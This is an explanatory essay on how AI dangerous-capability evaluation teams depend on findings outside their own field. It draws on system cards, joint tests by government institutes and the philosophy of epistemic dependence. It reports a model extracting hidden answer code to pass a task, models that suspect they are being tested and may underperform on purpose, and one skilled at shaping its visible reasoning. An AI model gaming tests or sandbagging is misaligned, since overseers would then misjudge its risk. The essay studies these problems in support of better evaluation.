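# How AI dangerous-capability evaluation teams rely on findings outside their own field

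## How dangerous-capability testing is divided among teams

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and some government institutes and non-profit groups run their own. The results influence whether the developer releases the model and with which safeguards. Developers connect test results to these decisions through capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they have said they will require stronger safeguards.

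No single group could run all of the tests well. A virologist who can see that a laboratory protocol would fail usually can't tell whether a piece of attack code would work, and a security specialist usually can't judge the protocol. Specialist teams in biology and chemistry, cyber security, automated AI research and misalignment therefore divide the work. Each team uses results that it cannot fully check, as does whoever writes the overall judgement. An out-of-domain finding is a result from a field in which the team using it has no specialist competence. The originating team is the one that produced the finding, and the relying team is the team or decision-maker that uses it in its own conclusion.

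Nobody seems to have published a study that directly measures how these teams treat one another's findings. Developers do publish the end product, above all the system card, which reports a model's test results at release. Readers can see from a system card which findings were placed together and their final wording, but not what a biologist told a security engineer in a meeting or whether anybody pushed back.

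### What each team tests

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno counts a model's skill as dangerous only when it weakens a real constraint on causing a specified harm, so an impressive skill is not necessarily dangerous. How much a skill weakens such a constraint depends on who is using the model, since a state laboratory already has most of what a novice lacks. Testers therefore have to start from an account of how the harm would come about, which takes specialist knowledge.

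Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses two capability thresholds for biology and chemistry. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines them. Fable and Mythos are two releases of the same model, and Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can stand in for the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons.

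Much of the biologist's job is finding errors in plans that read well. Anthropic's reviewers found order-of-magnitude scaling errors and guessed dose figures, and users who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often than other users. A plan that looks good on paper may also fail in the laboratory. Musheno's CSIS explainer cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants, using mid-2025 models, found no significant effect on completing the multistage work.

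Cyber tests are easier to score. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes tasks in which a model must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system, so a program can check whether it succeeded. But the institute found that performance varied greatly between areas of cyber security, so a model that does poorly in one area may still be helpful in another. Someone who knows how attackers work has to decide whether the tasks cover enough areas.

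Anthropic counts its threshold for automated AI research as crossed if a model could replace all of the company's own research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation. Recent models have beaten the highest human scores on many of the older automated tests, so Anthropic did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. It relied instead on its staff's daily experience with the model, an index of general capability and internal measures of research speed. Many of those measures are missing from the public version of its risk report (a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that tests models on long software and research tasks, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*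 that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Misalignment teams test whether a model pursues ends that its developers and users did not intend, and whether it could hide this. Anthropic's broadest test is an automated behavioural audit, which runs a model through thousands of simulated scenarios, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Its staff also monitor the model's use inside the company and analyse the model's internals. These teams need to be able to tell a bug or a badly worded instruction from a model that is working around its limits.

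All of these teams depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, training and effort that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Elicitation matters most for a negative finding, which is a report that a model has not reached a capability threshold. A model that completes an attack without cheating has shown that it can, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have been given the wrong tools. Before its change of name in February 2025, the AI Security Institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to elicit the most a motivated actor could get out of a model. Anthropic's card of September 2026 contains much the same admission about biology, even for expert researchers with long experience of language models.

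### One finding, from transcript to release

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. In the executive summary of the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It also sees no sustained doubling of its own pace of development that it can attribute to AI, and considers the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low.

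Anthropic's CB-2 judgement of Opus 5.5 draws on a comparison with an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 and found that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. The Mythos 5.1 card, from three weeks earlier, describes those weaknesses and how they were established.

The evidence begins as transcripts, the full text of what testers asked, what the model wrote and which tools it used. For Mythos 5.1, the people testing the model by hand generally used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version without the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, because refusals lower scores. This is sensible, but it means that the transcripts come from a version similar to the released model rather than the released model itself. They also leave out any approach that no tester thought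 to try.

Turning transcripts into scores discards the reasons. Anthropic asked experts to rate the model's help from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0, which on the rubric means nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. Did the third expert ask harder questions, or use the model badly, or just mark more strictly? The number cannot settle it. Automated scores have their own hidden choices. When Anthropic updated its multiple-choice virology test, Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, so the two models swapped places. (Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and it is probably right, but a reader who saw only one version of the test would have drawn a ranking from it.)

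METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and found that the result depended heavily on how its staff detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Before evaluators can calculate a score, they have to decide whether to count a run like that as a success, count it as a failure or exclude it.

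The domain team then turns the scores into a judgement, and the evidence against that judgement is no longer visible. Mythos 5.1 passed several of Anthropic's markers of notable capability. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks where the marker was 0.80. On an RNA prediction task, one of its eight runs beat the best of 57 human participants, who came from the top of the American job market in that field. In a planning exercise on crop disease, run with the firm Frontier Design Group, plant-disease specialists and general microbiologists both had the model's help, and graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Anthropic agreed with the firm that the generalists had largely overcome the expertise gap in that scenario.

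But the experts also reported failings. The model rarely produced novel ideas, reassured users about obstacles until they challenged it, sometimes misrepresented the literature, and ignored stated constraints in its laboratory plans. Anthropic gave these failings more weight and concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not CB-2. That conclusion may well be correct, but Anthropic also suspected that the failings were somewhat worse in the helpful-only version the experts had used, and said this modestly reduced its confidence. If the suspicion is right, the experts' accounts would understate the released version's capabilities, and therefore its risk.

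Most of this is missing from the summary line. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.1 summary that it held the judgement "with some uncertainty", but the corresponding paragraph for Opus 5.5 has no such phrase. The Opus 5.5 judgement also rests on a chain of comparisons. Opus 5.5 is modestly different from Mythos 5.1, which was modestly better than Mythos 5, which Anthropic had placed below the threshold. Each step is reasonable, but a reader who sees only the last one cannot tell how large the combined difference is. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought it made sense to carry over a judgement in this way for an earlier model, provided that lower cost and higher speed did not change the answer. He was less happy about automated research, complaining that the tests had saturated and that Anthropic was "going on vibes".

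A summary can also mislead on plain facts. Anthropic opens the Mythos 5.1 card's summary of threshold findings by stating that all the evaluations in the section used the final snapshot. Two pages later it explains that several of the biology scores came from the earlier one. And in the Opus 5.5 summary, the judgement on AI research has the support of external testing that was "consistent with this determination". METR (2026), one of the external testers, had ten business days of access for its capability tests and wrote that it had not set out to verify claims about any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. (What outside assessors may test and publish depends on their agreements with developers, a subject for a later section.)

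The release decision comes last. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), organisations whose biology research suffers can apply for verified access, and Anthropic sends most cyber security tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. These restrictions are based on contested evidence, but a researcher whose request is blocked cannot tell which finding led to the block. Some of the doubt is still reflected in the safeguards, since Anthropic explained in the Mythos 5.1 card that it had expanded them as a precaution even though it had not applied the CB-2 label. A team that read only the summary line would miss that Anthropic had acted more cautiously than the line suggested.

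### Why one team's finding depends on another's

Each team's result depends partly on evidence from other teams. The clearest reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. When a biology team reports that it found no dangerous capability, it assumes that the model was trying to succeed at the tests. The misalignment team investigates whether that assumption is true.

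Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges Opus 5.5 often seems to suspect it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in real situations harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that before testing there is a 20% chance that a model is above the biology threshold. Suppose also that the tests catch a capable model 90% of the time if it tries, and that a model below the threshold always fails them. After a negative result, the chance that the model is above the threshold is

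(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

Now the misalignment team reports a 30% chance that a capable model would recognise the tests and hold back completely. The tests then miss a capable model with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and the same negative result leaves

(0.2 × 0.37) / (0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8) ≈ 8.5%.

The chance is three and a half times as high, though none of the biology transcripts have changed. The biology team would not have learned of the increase from its own work.

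The result here depends on the 30% figure, and there is little real evidence for such a number. A model that suspects a test still needs some reason to underperform, and it has to do so without leaving traces. Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance when it monitored the use of Mythos 5.1. It also found the model to be among the most capable it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which it took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Evaluation awareness therefore weakens a negative finding but does not refute it, and nobody can state with much confidence how much it weakens it. The Mythos 5.1 card discusses possible underperformance on dangerous-capability tests in its alignment chapter, about a hundred pages after the biology results that the discussion bears on.

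One team's findings can also affect another team's assessment. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of how models had behaved in cyber security evaluations. It judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace human researchers partly because of faults in the model's behaviour, such as stating guesses as facts and failing to verify important claims. If better training removed those faults, the model would seem better aligned to the misalignment team and more capable to the team measuring its ability to do AI research.

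### What a relying team can do

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and the manager in charge asks every domain team to sign a one-page joint summary. One line reads "biology: below threshold". The cyber team is asked to sign even though it has no biologists and ran none of the biology tests.

1. It can accept the line and sign.
2. It can accept with stated limits, for instance by adding that the judgement is the biology team's alone and that the experts used an earlier snapshot.
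3. It can check part of the finding. Security engineers cannot judge a virology protocol, but they can read logs for crashed tools, runs that ended early and answers that leaked into the test environment.
4. It can ask for a repeat, say with the final snapshot or with more effort at elicitation.
5. It can decline to rely on the finding, sign for the cyber results only and make sure that none of its own conclusions needs the biology line to be true.

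Accepting another team's finding takes little effort, and people will do it for most findings. But a reader of the summary may then take four signatures for four judgements when only one team has looked at the evidence. If every team instead declined every finding from outside its field, nobody could write an overall judgement, and the release decision would go ahead with less to guide it. Asking for a test to be repeated can take weeks that the release schedule does not allow for.

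The page might also include the misalignment team's finding that the "model often suspects it is being tested". The cyber team still knows no biology, but it can ask whether the biology team had seen that finding when it reached its judgement, and whether anyone has searched the biology transcripts for signs that the model was holding back. If nobody has, anyone who signed the page without a caveat would be vouching for a biology finding that the misalignment team's finding has put in doubt.

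## When it is reasonable to rely on a finding one cannot check

Before the cyber team's engineers sign a page that lists biology as "below threshold", they have to decide whether it is reasonable to rely on people whose work they can't judge. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means believing something because another person has the evidence for it. Their writing is mostly about scientists, doctors and patients. Applying it to AI evaluation relies on an analogy that nobody seems to have tested.

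### Knowledge that no single person has

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) described two people, A and B. A has evidence for a claim, while B has none but has good reasons to think that A has carried out the necessary inquiry. Hardwig argued that B then has good reasons to believe the claim too, even if B could not do the inquiry or assess A's evidence, and perhaps could not understand it.

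He held that B's reasons support the belief that A knows what he is talking about, but that hearing of A's evidence does not strengthen the case for the claim itself. Many philosophers would object that testimony is a kind of evidence. This objection matters little here, because everyone can agree that B's reasons are only as good as A's, and so the cyber team's signature adds nothing to the evidence about biology.

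Hardwig's main example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 events to isolate 47. No one person could have done this, and many coauthors on such a paper would not know how their colleagues got a given number in it.

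He turned the example into a chain of five people, which fits a release decision rather well:

- An engineer knows that the test software ran properly.
- A biologist knows that the engineer knows this, and knows that if the software ran properly, the model failed at the steps that matter.
- A misalignment researcher knows that the model was trying.
- The author of the overall judgement knows that the biologist and the misalignment researcher know these things, and that a model which tried and failed in this way is below the threshold.
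- The release manager knows that the author knows.

Hardwig offered two accounts of who knows a finding when no one person has all the evidence for it. On the first, the manager knows "vicariously" that the model is below the threshold, without having the evidence. On the second, the group knows it and no individual does. He thought that rejecting both would mean denying that most of modern science is knowledge.

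That is a good argument that reliance can be reasonable, but it is little help in judging a particular case. If the engineer is wrong about the software, the biologist, the author and the manager will all be wrong too, and no less confident. In physics, later measurements can also correct an error. One of the 99 authors expected another group to produce a considerably better measurement within three years. A correction would come too late for a release decision, because by then the developer will have released the model and probably several successors.

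### Whether such trust is blind

One objection is that B's trust is blind, because if B can't assess A's evidence, B may also be unable to tell whether A is an expert.

Hardwig conceded much of this. A layman can catch the more obvious quacks by asking questions, but he would usually have to know what doctors know to confirm that his doctor is incompetent. He can ask other doctors, but then he is relying on them too. Hardwig even held that a layman cannot rationally refuse to defer to someone he accepts as an expert. The layman may raise an objection, but the expert decides whether it is good.

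Hardwig thought a layman may still refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, is covering for colleagues or is giving way to pressure. He thought such suspicions count for more from a layman than from a peer, because a peer can detect a colleague's bias by testing his arguments. These exceptions matter at an AI developer, where the biology team works for the company that wants to release the model. This doesn't show that the team is biased, but it gives the cyber team a legitimate reason to ask for evidence beyond the biology team's word.

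In a second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig asked what would make A's word good enough. According to Rolin's summary in *Trust in Science*, he answered that A must have good character, which means being honest, competent in the field, conscientious, and able to judge the limits of his own knowledge. Other philosophers have suggested that B can rely on incentives instead, since a scientist who cheats risks his career. Karen Frost-Arnold, whom Rolin discusses, objects that this assumes someone will detect the cheating and punish it effectively. Peer reviewers do not audit every stage of the research, and journals and universities can often impose discipline only locally. Hardwig himself commented that no institution is "people-proof". Rolin sensibly concludes that evidence of character and evidence about institutions supplement each other.

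So B's trust need not be blind if B has some evidence of either kind. A release manager who has watched the biology lead admit mistakes for three years has quite a lot of this evidence, far more than a cyber engineer who met her last week.

Rolin also reports Torsten Wilholt's argument that evidence is never conclusive, so anyone who accepts or rejects a hypothesis has to decide how much risk of error is tolerable. That depends on how bad each error would be. A biologist who writes "below threshold" has therefore judged how bad a missed danger would be compared with a false alarm. A team that relies on the finding accepts that judgment along with the biology, usually without seeing it. The cyber engineers can have a view on how bad a missed danger would be, even though they are laymen in biology.

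### What a relying team can check in part

So far B has been someone who can check nothing, which is rare inside a company. Wagenknecht (2014), in *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice*, distinguishes two forms of dependence. A scientist's dependence on a colleague is opaque if she lacks the expertise to do the colleague's work and to assess it thoroughly. It is translucent if she has that expertise but has left the work to the colleague, for instance to save time. Wagenknecht adds that many real relationships fall between the two.

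It helps to consider the parts of the biology finding separately. The cyber team cannot assess the virology, but it can partly assess the test logs. Its ability to judge whether twelve tasks are enough to support a general conclusion is somewhere in between. Hardwig's rule that the expert has the last word applies to the virology, but it would be odd to apply it to the logs.

In *Social Epistemology of Research Groups*, Wagenknecht studies a planetary science group and a molecular biology laboratory, drawing partly on observation and interviews. Her fieldwork suggested that scientists do not trust one another completely. According to Rolin, she found that a scientist's trust in a colleague comes in degrees and is rarely the only reason for believing what the colleague says. Scientists also question the colleague and judge the answers, compare the claim with what they already know, and rely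 on the practices and institutions of their science. They usually end up partly understanding the evidence and having reasons to think the colleague reliable.

A cyber engineer who cannot check a biologist's finding can easily ask her which result came closest to changing her mind, and whether the experts had enough time with the model. A specific answer that fits the rest of the page is some reason to rely on the finding, but a fluent answer can still be wrong. Wagenknecht acknowledged that one team she followed, at a Danish university in 2010 and 2011, got on well, so studying it could reveal little about distrust. Evaluation teams under release pressure may behave differently.

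Andersen and Wagenknecht (2013), in *Epistemic dependence in interdisciplinary groups*, analysed how experts from different fields depend on each other when they cooperate in a research group. Andersen (2016), in *Collaboration, Interdisciplinarity, and the Epistemology of Contemporary Science*, argued that to combine their results, collaborators need what she calls interlocking expertise, which means understanding enough of the other field's concepts to fit its contribution to their own. They learn those concepts in simplified form, so they still have to defer to the specialist on the details.

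Andersen's more worrying point is that a result combining several disciplines has no well-defined community whose members can all be expected to scrutinise it. In the traditional picture of a single discipline, any member can scrutinise any other member's result, which is how errors are found. Andersen considers this picture partly a legend, since even people with the same training differ in what they can assess. An overall judgement on a model draws on at least four fields, and perhaps nobody in the company is competent in more than two.

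### The duties of a translator

Somebody also has to explain the biology finding in terms a security engineer or a manager can use. That person is in effect a translator, and there is a good argument that translators take on duties that ordinary experts do not.

Some readers can't judge a virology result but can read virology papers well enough to notice that other virologists dispute it. Readers who can't follow the papers at all depend on whoever explains the finding to them, both for its content and for how far to believe it. A person reading a novel in translation is in a similar position, since she cannot see where the translator had to choose between two meanings. She could compare translations if several existed. But few people know two distant fields, so there is often only one explanation of a finding, and hardly anyone can criticise it.

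On this argument, a translator should be neutral on matters that specialists dispute, and should say so clearly wherever she is not. Even if she has excellent reasons for siding with one camp, her readers still need to know that the specialists disagree. For example, the chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1 disagreed sharply, and a translator who reports only their average rating, or only the conclusion, hides that dispute from everyone who cannot read the original reports.

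Most misleading summaries probably come from honest people who are short of space, and a rule about what they may not leave out would help them. This duty is useless with a dishonest translator, who will also be unreliable about her own neutrality.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Suppose the cyber team receives conflicting opinions about the model's biology capabilities. The developer's biology team thinks the model is below the threshold, but an outside assessor (an organisation other than the developer that tests the model) thinks it is above. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a non-expert can use in such a case. The line "biology: below threshold" contains none of this evidence, so the cyber team would have to gather it.

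The cyber team may be unable to follow the virology, but it can see whether each side answers the other's objections. Goldman regarded this as indirect evidence at best, because an expert who has a rebuttal ready may know more or may just be the better debater. Putting the two biologists in one room for an hour would still be worthwhile. If the assessor says the tests used an old snapshot and the biology lead has no reply, the engineers can see that something is wrong without knowing any virology.

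If three more biologists side with the developer's team, how much support they add depends on how they reached their opinions, as Goldman pointed out. Someone who would have agreed with the team whether it was right or wrong adds nothing. Watson (2022), in *Epistemic neighbors*, describes this problem from his work as a hospital ethicist. When his service asks a second physician to review a treatment plan independently, the second physician too often replies only that the first is a good doctor, so the file contains two opinions but only one physician's assessment of the patient. The cyber team should ask whether the other biologists read the transcripts before or after they heard the conclusion.

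Appraisals of the experts themselves include their degrees, their positions and the opinions of people who know the field. These help to establish that both sides know virology, but a capability test also requires skill at elicitation, and a virology degree is not evidence of that. A distinguished virologist who has spent four hours with language models may get less out of one than a good graduate student would.

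The developer's biologists work for a company that wants to sell the model, and the assessor may want to keep its access or become known for finding dangers. Evidence of such interests and biases is easy to obtain, but it doesn't help much in deciding which side to trust. It doesn't help at all in choosing among the developer's internal teams, since they all have the same employer.

Goldman put a lot of weight on track records, because even a novice can sometimes verify a prediction after the event. For example, someone who can't calculate when an eclipse will happen can still see whether it occurs on the predicted day. Findings about biology thresholds have no set date on which they can be checked. A wrong negative finding may come to light only if somebody later draws the capability out of the model, and the safeguards may prevent that. The team could keep a substitute record, such as how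 often better elicitation later overturned its negative findings, or how well it predicted the next model's scores. Without such a record, a reputation for reliability mostly means that no error has been discovered.

Watson advises a novice to consult a "council of trust", a group of people from different but neighbouring fields who are free to disagree. For the biology line, that might be a laboratory technician, a statistician and someone from public health. He says councils fail when the specialty is so isolated that it has few neighbours, when the novice picks people who share her bias, and when the problem is so new that the experts are unsure, as with the coronavirus in early 2020. The third is a serious limitation here because dangerous-capability evaluation is a young field.

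### Judging outside one's field

A team that has learned to distrust one-line summaries may start judging the underlying evidence without the expertise to do so. For example, a security engineer might read the biology transcripts, find the model's answers vague and say they look harmless. Nathan Ballantyne, in *Knowing Our Limits* (2019), calls this epistemic trespassing, in which an expert in one field passes judgement in another where he lacks the evidence or the skill to interpret it. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who promoted vitamin C as a cure for cancer. Trespassing misleads the audience as well as the expert, because people who rightly trust him in his own field can't always tell where that field ends.

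Ballantyne treats any crossing into another field as suspect at first sight, and he advises people who cross to lower their confidence. But because most important questions involve several fields, he allows "easements": crossing is more reasonable if a colleague from the other field has looked at the answer and thinks it sounds right.

Watson replies that fields are more like neighbouring farms than fenced ranches, because neighbours know roughly what each other does and can point out a problem without giving offence. In his best example, an oncologist recommends a bone marrow transplant, but the haematologist in charge rejects the advice because she knows the patient cannot absorb enough nutrition to qualify. She was right to overrule a specialist on a question about cancer treatment because she could see more of the patient's condition. In Watson's view, a person's authority extends as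 far as the two fields overlap on the problem at hand. A hospital lawyer who helped to draft the policy on brain death may comment on those criteria, but would be trespassing if she commented on ventilator settings.

His empirical support is weaker than his examples. He cites studies in which team-based medicine reduced errors by around 20%, but these measured teamwork and training in general, and he calls the support indirect. He also mentions 21 problems that chemists at the drug company Eli Lilly had failed to solve. Outsiders solved just over a third of them, which is impressive but leaves most of them unsolved.

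The disagreement between Ballantyne and Watson matters less for evaluation teams than it seems to, because both would let the cyber engineer ask about a crashed tool. It matters more whether an outsider is questioning a finding or dismissing a concern, since questioning requires much less competence. If the engineer raises a mistaken doubt about the biology finding, the biologists can answer him and lose an hour. But if he dismisses their concern because the transcripts look harmless to him, he may remove the only warning.

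### What a second negative finding adds

Numbers make the points about independence and weak tests easier to see. All figures from here on are illustrative. Unlike the test in the earlier example about evaluation awareness, this one can also flag a safe model by mistake.

Suppose that 10% of models like this one are above the biology threshold. The test detects 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the models below. Imagine 1,000 such models, of which 100 are above and 900 below. The test misses 20 of the 100 and correctly passes 810 of the 900. It therefore returns 830 negative findings, and in 20 of those cases the model is really above the threshold:

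20 / (20 + 810) ≈ 2.4%.

One negative finding has reduced the probability from 10% to 2.4%. Now suppose that the testers used poor prompts or the wrong tools, so that the test detects only 40% of the models above the threshold. It misses 60, and the probability after a negative finding is

60 / (60 + 810) ≈ 6.9%.

The summary page would have the same wording in both cases. A cyber team that assumed good elicitation would estimate the risk at about a third of its real value.

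Next, a second team tests the model and also reports a negative. If its test is just as strong and its mistakes are independent of the first team's, it misses only 4 of the remaining 20 and passes 729 of the 810:

4 / (4 + 729) ≈ 0.5%.

But if the second team uses the same prompts, the same snapshot and the same supplier's questions, and so repeats the first result every time, it misses the same 20 models and passes the same 810, and the probability stays at 2.4%. The second test has cost money and raised confidence without adding evidence. This is correlated error, a mistake that two checks share because they use the same data, method, supplier or assumption. It has happened in practice, when a shared cyber-test environment turned out not to be isolated. Most real pairs of tests will fall between exact repetition and full independence. If the second test copies the first half of the time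 and is independent otherwise, the probability falls to about 1.5%.

Findings on different questions combine in another way. Suppose the joint summary has four lines, each with a 95% chance of being right, and that errors in one are independent of errors in the others. The chance that the whole page is right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 81%.

If errors in the four findings were independent, each finding would need to be about 98.7% reliable for the whole page to be right 95% of the time. If the findings were each 95% reliable but always right or wrong together, the page would be entirely right 95% of the time and entirely wrong the other 5%. That might be more dangerous, because the teams could no longer catch an error by noticing that one line contradicted another.

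### When a check is worth its cost

A cross-check, in which people who did not produce a finding examine it, can mean anything from reading the logs to repeating the whole test. The same figures give a rule for choosing. Suppose that the release will otherwise go ahead with the ordinary safeguards, and that the manager will impose stronger ones if the check raises an alarm. Let

- p be the probability that the model is above the threshold despite the negative finding,
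- d be the probability that the check would catch a dangerous model that the first test missed,
- L be the loss that stronger safeguards would then prevent,
- C be the cost of the check,
- q be the probability that the check raises an alarm, rightly or wrongly, and
- S be the cost of the stronger safeguards, including any delay.

The check gains p × d × L on average. It costs C, plus q × S for acting on alarms. So it is worth doing when

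p × d × L > C + q × S.

Suppose a full repeat of the biology test costs 1 unit, stronger safeguards cost 5, and releasing a dangerous model without those safeguards would cause a loss of 200. After the first negative finding, p is 2.4%. The table gives the average net gain from each of four possible checks.

| Check | Cost | Catches a missed danger (d) | Flags a safe model | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
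| Independent repeat | 1 | 80% | 10% | +2.3 |
| Repeat that copies the first test half the time | 1 | 40% | 5% | +0.6 |
| Repeat that always copies the first test | 1 | 0% | 0% | −1.0 |
| Security engineers read the logs | 0.1 | 10% | 1% | +0.3 |

The most important quantity is d, the share of dangerous models missed by the first test that a further check would catch. It is easy to get wrong, because a repeat with the same prompts may detect 80% of dangerous models in general and still catch none of those that the first test missed. Reading the logs catches far less than a repeat, but it takes so little effort that it is still worth doing.

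The rule stops applying once p is high enough that the expected loss from release with ordinary safeguards already exceeds the loss from using stronger ones. With a p of 2.4%, the expected loss from release is 4.8 units, slightly less than the 5 units lost by using stronger safeguards. If the manager learns that elicitation was weak, p is 6.9% and the expected loss is 13.8 units. She should then tighten the safeguards immediately and treat a second test as a possible reason to relax them. Anthropic did roughly this when it expanded the biological safeguards on Mythos 5.1 without declaring the threshold crossed.

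Hardwig observed that scientists don't repeat one another's experiments unless the experiment is important and "something seems fishy about it". That is sensible when an error would waste a few years. But when the loss from an error (L) is very large, even a small probability of error (p) justifies a check, even if nothing looks wrong.

Nobody knows the true values, and L is the most uncertain. The answer also depends on who pays, because the developer pays for the check and the safeguards, while much of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. In the example, the independent repeat is worthwhile only if the loss exceeds about 82 units. A developer that counted only 40% of the 200-unit loss would put it at 80 and decide not to check.

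## What happens when several teams run the same test

In the worked example, an independent repeat was the most valuable check on a negative finding, but a repeat that copied the first team's mistakes was worthless. The best public evidence on real repeats comes from three joint testing exercises that an international network of government AI institutes published between November 2024 and July 2025. (The network has since changed its name and issued written guidance, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026).) The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test together, so their reports describe what went wrong in more detail than a system card usually does.

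### Mistakes and defensible choices

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes this pilot. One of the tests was GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems that a program can mark. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Scores still ranged from 89.9% for the Singaporean team to 96.4% for the American team.

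The teams met every week and had recorded their settings as they worked. They exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to output parsing and token limits. Output parsing is the step in which a program picks the final answer out of the model's text. If the model writes "$18.00" and the program searches only for "18" at the end of a line, the program can mark a correct answer wrong. A token limit caps the length of a reply (a token is a word or part of one), so a model that reasons at length may run out of room before it answers.

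After the teams debugged the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Its error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so about three in five of the original errors came from the test set-up rather than the model. Both faults tend to lower scores, which on a dangerous-capability test would make a model look safer than it is.

A score of 89.9% does not look wrong on its own. The teams looked for an error because the other two scores were different, but they could not tell from the scores alone which team had made it. They found out by checking the logs. If two of the three teams had used the faulty parser, a majority vote would have picked the wrong score.

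The same three teams also ran SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions the passage does not answer. Its F1 score combines precision (P, how much of the model's answer is correct) with recall (R, how much of the correct answer the model gave):

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R).

Here the teams deliberately wrote different prompts to find out how much the prompts mattered.

| Team | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | Prompting on SQuAD 2.0 |
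|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (corrected from 89.9) | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

The American team spent extra time improving its prompts and scored more than nine points above the British team. Neither team made an error, so debugging cannot close the gap. The British figure might be more useful to a company that wants to know what customers get from a plain question, but the American one is better for a team that wants to know what the model can do. Still better prompts would probably raise it further.

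If a developer had set a threshold of 80 on this test, two competent teams would have reported that the model was below it, and one would have reported that it was above. A team relying on only one of these results would not know that the answer depended on the prompt. The network's members therefore reported a range of scores across prompting strategies, which is more useful than an average.

One way to tell a mistake from a choice is to show each team the other's code and logs. If a team then withdraws its number, it had made a mistake. If both teams stand by their numbers, the team relying on the results needs both numbers and the reason for each. Some cases remain unclear. For example, the American and British GSM8K scores still differ by 1.6 points, more than their two stated margins combined. The British team apparently used different worked examples, which may fully explain the gap.

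### Human graders and AI judges

Most safety tests don't have one right answer per problem, as GSM8K does, so evaluators have to grade the model's text, and they increasingly use another language model, known as an AI judge, to do it. The network compared AI judges with human graders in both of its later exercises.

In the February 2025 exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model out of its safeguards. On average, human graders found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results were generally a little worse in other languages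 than in English.

The institutes mostly divided the work and repeated only part of it. Singapore's institute generated the responses in all ten languages, and the other institutes graded them. Any error in how Singapore ran the models could therefore affect every language. Japan and Australia reran the tests in Japanese and Mandarin, but with the same settings and only slight differences in the computing environment. Their reruns could reveal a hardware problem but not a badly chosen setting.

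The AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of Japanese responses, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. Disagreement exceeded 5% in six of the ten languages. The most common cause was a response that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one test, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the response because of the warning, but the human grader thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

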